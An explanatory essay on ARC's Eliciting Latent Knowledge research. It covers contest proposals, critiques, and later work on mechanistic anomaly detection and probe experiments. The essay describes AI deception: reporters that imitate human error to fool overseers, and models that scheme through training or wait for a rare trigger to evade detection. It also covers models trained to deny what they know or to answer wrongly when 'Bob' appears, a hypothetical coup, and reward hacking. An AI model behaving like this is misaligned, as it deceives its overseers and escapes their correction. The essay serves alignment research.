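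A trainer could penalise such jumps by finding pairs of cases where the predictor's internal states are close and comparing the reporter's answers. ARC replied that close internal states may represent very different worlds. If a predictor stored what it knows as sentences, adding "not" to one of them would be a small change but could mean that the diamond is gone. The translator's answers would then have to jump, and the simulator's might look smoother.

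One could also train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but it is unclear whether a smooth representation always exists. The world can behave abruptly; a slight change in a ball's momentum, for example, can put it somewhere very different a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had not found a definition of continuity that reliably favoured the translator, but it did not rule out that someone could.

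### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an anonymous entrant known as P, won prizes for proposing to limit what the reporter can see. In one version, another model compresses the predictor's state into a summary that is enough to answer a large set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. A reporter that reads only this summary would struggle to work out what a viewer will believe, but it could still answer the questions honestly.

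But the compressor could do the simulating by working out how likely each possible combination of answers would seem to a person and giving the likelier combinations shorter codes. The summary would then contain only the answers a person would give, including the mistakes. It could even be shorter than an honest summary, because it would leave out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

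Finding the best code in the obvious way would take an enormous amount of computation. A hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of answers, and the obvious method also goes through every possible world to find their probabilities. To defeat the strategy, ARC had to assume that some shortcut finds a nearly as good code with little computation. It acknowledged that compression does seem to make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed, and expected that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and imitate people in others.

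### Training a sequence of reporters

Another idea was to start with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer, and train a series of slightly stronger predictors, each with its own reporter. The trainer penalises each reporter for how much it differs from the previous one, rather than for its complexity. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes for proposals of this kind.

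Suppose the simulator takes a million parameters, as before, and each new predictor adds 100,000 to the translator. Each update to the translator then takes a tenth as many parameters as switching to the simulator, however large the translator becomes. The Alignment Research Center connected this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that requires only small changes.

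It fails if the predictor begins to represent the world in a fundamentally different way. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor that tracks cells might start to track moving objects as well. The predictor can give the new method a tiny weight at first and increase it gradually, so its forecasts can change smoothly. But the reporter needs a new translator as soon as it has to use the new method at all. If that translator takes ten million parameters, adding the human simulator for this part takes only one million. The reporter then translates what the predictor represents in the old way and simulates a person for the rest.

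The builder could reply that a good predictor might learn to convert between its two methods, and that the reporter could reuse the conversion. ARC thought one could easily assume that the predictor would forecast better by using the same capacity to improve the new method. Because this was also a further assumption about how the predictor develops, the idea earned prizes.

### A disputed entry

After the results appeared, P objected that ARC had misclassified another of their entries, which had received an honourable mention. The entry reversed the usual direction of the reporter. P proposed training a model to generate the predictor's internal state from a question and its answer, with a penalty on complexity. To answer a new question Q when the predictor is in state z, one tries each possible answer A and applies Bayes' rule:

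P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) · P(z | Q, A)

If "safe" and "gone" are equally likely beforehand, and the model assigns the actual state 20 times as much probability given "gone" as given "safe", then the probability of "gone" is 20/21, or about 95%. P argued that a generator can learn a direct link from "diamond" to the way the predictor represents a diamond. A generator that also allowed for fakes that people would call diamonds would do extra work without performing any better on correctly labelled data.

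P had assumed that ARC rejected the entry because a reporter could randomise its answers. Christiano replied that ARC had grouped it with the proposals to help another AI. P answered that hidden information would not help here, because the generator did best by matching the true distribution of states. Christiano conceded that he had misremembered the entry. He later realised that he had been discussing P's second submission, while P meant the fifth.

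Once they were discussing the same proposal, Christiano agreed that it seemed more promising than the versions that hidden information could defeat. He still suspected a failure like the one that broke the penalty on late variables. The generator might treat the given answer as correct until it generates a tampered-with camera, then stop using the answer before determining what happened to the diamond. He said this was not yet a formal counterexample. P replied that dropping the answer this way would not help the generator on the training data, where people are always right, but later withdrew that comment.

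The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its standards differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest, and that an entry without a prize was not necessarily poor. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they converged more than it had expected. This is only weak evidence that ARC had not missed an easy answer, because the entrants had all started from its report and list of counterexamples.

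## How was the report criticised, and what has come of the problem since?

Some critics objected to the standard ARC used to reject so many strategies, and others doubted that ELK was the right problem to work on.

### The worst-case standard

Christiano and colleagues chose the worst-case standard mainly because they feared that methods would fail soon after AI surpasses people. Experiments may give little warning, because today's models are too weak to show the failure. Once models are strong enough to show it, there may be too little time to develop other methods.

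They also suspect that the worst case is easier to work on. They can try many strategies on paper, against simple cases such as the Bayes net, in the time it takes to build and test one, and an ambitious goal leaves fewer strategies to search through. Many machine-learning researchers had told them that theoretical alignment work lacks feedback, so theorists can't tell when they are wrong. The authors share this worry about much of the field, but think counterexamples provide the feedback.

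An obvious objection is that strategies should be ranked by how much they would reduce the risk. A strategy that fails for one strange kind of predictor may still be the best available, but the report's method rules it out along with hopeless ones. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its method may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

Christiano and colleagues expect that a best guess at solving ELK in practice would use many of the rejected strategies, and that knowing how each one fails would help people see what to watch for. How much protection a combination gives depends on whether its parts fail together. Three penalties that each fail in 20% of cases would all fail in only 0.8% of cases if their failures were independent, but in 20% if they failed in the same cases. Most of the report's penalties fail for the same reason, that translation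 is computationally demanding, so their failures may well coincide.

A reader who commented on the Alignment Research Center's prize results thought that requiring a method to work for every possible model ruled out the most promising solutions. Training data always fit many different models, so choosing the right one requires some assumption about structure, which such a method can't make.

In logical terms, training a reporter amounts to looking for an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes the labelled answers true. Many interpretations may do this, including some that match the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of something else, and a larger predictor allows more of them. A penalty on complexity removes some of the strange ones, but the labels give the trainer no reason to prefer interpretations that match what the variables represent in the predictor.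 One remedy is to track the predictor during training and record what each new concept refers to as it forms. ARC later turned to monitoring training, though it still hoped for a method that works for any model.

### The place of ELK in a plan for alignment

Christiano and colleagues illustrate their larger plan with a deliberately silly example. In it, the most efficient way to produce extremely intelligent AI is to train it to bake delicious cakes, which people score from 1 to 10. The resulting AI, Cakey, eventually stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes 10 forever. They hope to gain Cakey's knowledge without building Cakey, and their plan for doing so has four steps.

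1. Search for instructions that would let people with AI assistants bake as well as Cakey.
2. The best instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". Solve ELK to find the things people care about in them, such as whether anyone is alive.
3. Have people use this knowledge to score possible futures. They should favour futures that keep people safe and leave the hard choices to those who come later.
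4. Train a new AI on those scores.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that ELK contains much of the difficulty of the whole plan. Even with perfect scores, the new AI might behave well in training only so that it can seek power once deployed. The report suggests that work on ELK might help here too, because both problems call for a penalty that favours an honest model over another with the same training loss.

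They also argue that optimists about alignment already rely on some answer to ELK. Some expect honesty to generalise easily, or a practical method to turn up. Others expect that people will need only weaker AI, which they can supervise by breaking its work into pieces they understand, and that this AI can then help with the rest. The authors had met nobody who would accept a world in which AIs build a factory in Tanzania and no one can tell whether it makes drones designed to kill everybody.

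*ELK shaving*, a short LessWrong post, objects that trusting the reporter's answer is no different from trusting the AI not to deceive people, and that a sufficiently clever AI will get round any constraint. This fairly describes what happens if training yields the wrong reporter, but it does not show that training must do so. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state because nobody can simply trust what the AI says.

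Newcomers were often unsure how much ELK was meant to cover. Some asked whether it was the whole alignment problem. It is not, since Christiano and colleagues say they leave out the complexity of human values, the incentives of powerful optimisers and the choice of a decision theory, among other things. Others asked how anyone could obtain such a capable predictor before it had overpowered people, or whether a reporter able to interpret it would itself have to be superintelligent, and therefore dangerous.

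### Soares and the sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI made the worry about the reporter part of a broader criticism in July 2022. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while its alignment fails to keep up. He thinks this is the hard part of the problem and that most research plans assume it away. Under the name of ELK, he discussed a plan drawn from conversations with the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In this plan, a reporter would reveal when a developing AI began to consider deception, and further training would remove the behaviour. Soares warned that he might be misrepresenting the plan.

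His first objection is that the new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Humanity's sudden technological growth came from knowledge that built up in culture, with little change in genes. If an AI improves itself in a similar way, adjusting its parameters may not correct it quickly enough.

He also doubts that the reporter could keep up. Someone who scanned mammals' brains throughout their evolution might learn to decode the visual cortex well, but find those tools of little use once one species began to think about topology. A reporter that did keep up would itself need great abilities, and people would then have to keep it honest through the same sudden change, which is the problem they started with.

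ARC replied that the reporter learns alongside the predictor, so at each step of gradient descent it only has to adjust to a small change, rather than interpret an unfamiliar, fully trained model from scratch. ARC had also considered sources of ability other than gradient descent, such as a search that the model runs internally or an AI that redesigns its own way of thinking, and found real difficulties but none that looked fatal. It argued that an AI that was aligned before such a redesign would also want its new ways of thinking to stay aligned. ARC asked for a concrete example of reasoning that would defeat the reporter, and thought the idea of a sharp left turn was too vague to provide one.

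ARC and Soares disagree about how to make progress on a problem that nobody can yet state precisely. If stating the problem is the hard part, researchers who work only on concrete failures may never get to it. But ARC could reply that existing strategies already fail for simpler reasons, so nobody has yet seen a strategy overcome those and then fail because of a sharp left turn. Soares does identify a limit of the report, which considers only models trained by gradient descent, but he does not show that ELK is insoluble for those models.

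Christiano has since become more explicit about expecting continuity. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he argues that going from a model that tries to hack a website to earn reward to one that would try to take over a government requires no conceptually surprising change, only the same behaviour in smarter models.

### The forecasts

When the report came out, ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem. ARC was optimistic partly because it had at first thought the core difficulty was finding any training loss that prefers the direct translator, and several of its penalties seemed to do this in the simplest case.

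After the contest, Mark Xu told a reader of the Alignment Research Center's results that a solution to the entire problem was still plausible, with "maybe 1/3rd chance". He thought that roughly nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed a fundamental obstacle. Xu's estimate may include the chance of finding a solution, while Christiano's 50% covered only whether one exists, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that ARC had lost confidence.

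By the end of 2022, ARC had neither solved the problem nor found a case that showed it to be impossible, but it did have a new approach. This approach changed what ARC worked on but has not yet produced a method for ELK, so whether it counts as the major progress to which Christiano had given a 25% chance is a matter of judgment.

### From reporters to explanations

In November 2022 ARC published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, on a question it called central to its approach to ELK. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent unless they know of a connection. For example, they expect infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, because there would be infinitely many if primes were scattered at random with the right density. ARC wanted a general account of such reasoning, including how an estimate should change when someone points out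 a connection.

The link to ELK is *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Suppose people could explain that the predictor's forecasts ordinarily show a diamond because there is one in the room and light from it reaches the camera. When the camera is filming a picture of a diamond instead, the forecast looks the same but this explanation no longer applies. A system that detected the change could reject the plan without translating all of the predictor's knowledge. ARC worked through a toy version in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, where the task is to identify moving patterns of cells from the readings of simple sensors. ARC hoped to use the same ideas to find a strawberry in a model of quantum physics.

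The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then made the explanations themselves its main subject. It later described its focus as combining mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification. By 2024 it was also trying to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in any test. In a talk on *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton described experiments on small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat simple random sampling, but the best methods that only ran the models on well-chosen inputs did better still. These experiments tested a tool ARC might need, but did not test whether a model was reporting what it knew.

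ARC then moved to simpler networks, where it made faster progress. One of its researchers wrote in an ARC update that 2025 had brought the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress they had seen since 2022. Much of the work rests on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. The conjecture is that for every type of network, some method can estimate a network's average behaviour from its parameters at least as well as running the network on random inputs can, when accuracy is averaged over random networks of that type.

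In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer explains the difference between the two kinds of estimate. The task is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, the total is 40.

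| Method | Assumption about the unchecked numbers | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | They resemble the checked ones | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04 |
| Mechanistic estimate | Their scores average zero, and the checked ones say nothing about them | 40 ÷ 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004 |

The mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong if its assumptions are wrong. But it never relies on good behaviour on tested inputs as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, which is the mistake a deceptive model would exploit. ARC now has a mechanistic estimation algorithm that is more efficient than sampling for simple networks with random parameters.

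ARC hopes to watch a powerful model during training, record each structure as it forms, and use the record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. People would then train the model to make that estimate very small. ARC wants to watch the training because a finished network might be as hard to explain as a scrambled program. Cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does.

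Mechanistic anomaly detection has become an optional part of this plan, and Winer describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he does not think anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work. The original difficulty also remains in the part of the plan he considers most neglected. To train an AI towards good outcomes, people must reward it for improving the world rather than for persuading them that it has.

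David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, is much more sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argues that an automatic search for explanations would have to decide how much effort to spend on each part of a model, and that nobody knows how to do this. A later reply to his post says that ARC's plan has become more concrete and no longer seems to need such a decision. *ARC's research agenda* (2026), a review by a mathematician outside ARC, summarises two further obstacles from Matolcsi's posts. The first is that an anomaly detector must distinguish tampering from harmless behaviour in a new situation, and if a model schemes throughout training, the detector has no change to detect. The second is that a model could wait for an extremely rare signal before misbehaving, such as the factors of a number that is very hard to factor, so an estimate based on ordinary inputs would put the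 risk near zero. According to the review, Matolcsi thinks the full plan has almost no chance of success.

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This estimate covers both whether ARC succeeds and whether it does so in time, so it is not a revision of his earlier 50%. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

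Christiano now defends the work by estimating how much it would reduce risk, as critics of the worst-case standard might ask him to. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. In his example, ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. He also says that one of the main arguments against the project is that existing methods could probably work if people pushed them much harder, so a takeover might result from poor implementation, which a new theory would not prevent.

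### Experiments on language models

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to uncover knowledge that models demonstrably have but do not state. The researchers trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. In one family, the models answered as though the user were a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A second language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective involved writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue.

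The experiment tested an easier case than the hard one, in which people cannot supply the right label. The researchers had chosen each secret, so they could mark every guess, and the secrets were easy to put into words. The experiment shows that a model's denial can be easy to get round, but not how to recognise a true answer about an event that nobody understands.

An earlier method does without labels altogether. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each question into two opposite statements, such as "the answer is yes" and "the answer is no". They trained a small *probe*, a simple function of the model's internal activations, to give each statement a probability. If these are p and q, the loss to minimise is:

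(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly.

Burns and colleagues come closer to the hard case because they train their probe without human answers. But they tested it on questions with known answers, and the human simulator would satisfy the loss equally well, so the loss alone cannot be used to separate what the model knows from what a person would believe. For example, someone fooled by a picture of the diamond might give 99% to the diamond being safe and 1% to the opposite, which is consistent because the two add up to 100%.

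EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built its own ELK project on this method. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on the truthful cases and tested whether they still found the right answer when the prompt included "Bob". They scored each probe on how well it separated true statements from false ones. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference between the truthful and untruthful cases, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. A simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection also flagged the untruthful cases with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

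This design resembles the baseline strategy, since the probe learns from easy cases and has to generalise to harder ones. The results give some support to the hope that honesty generalises in practice. But the researchers knew the right answer to every question and had trained the models to represent both the truth and Bob's errors. The ontology mismatch that worried Christiano and colleagues hardly arises when people can already work out the hidden fact.
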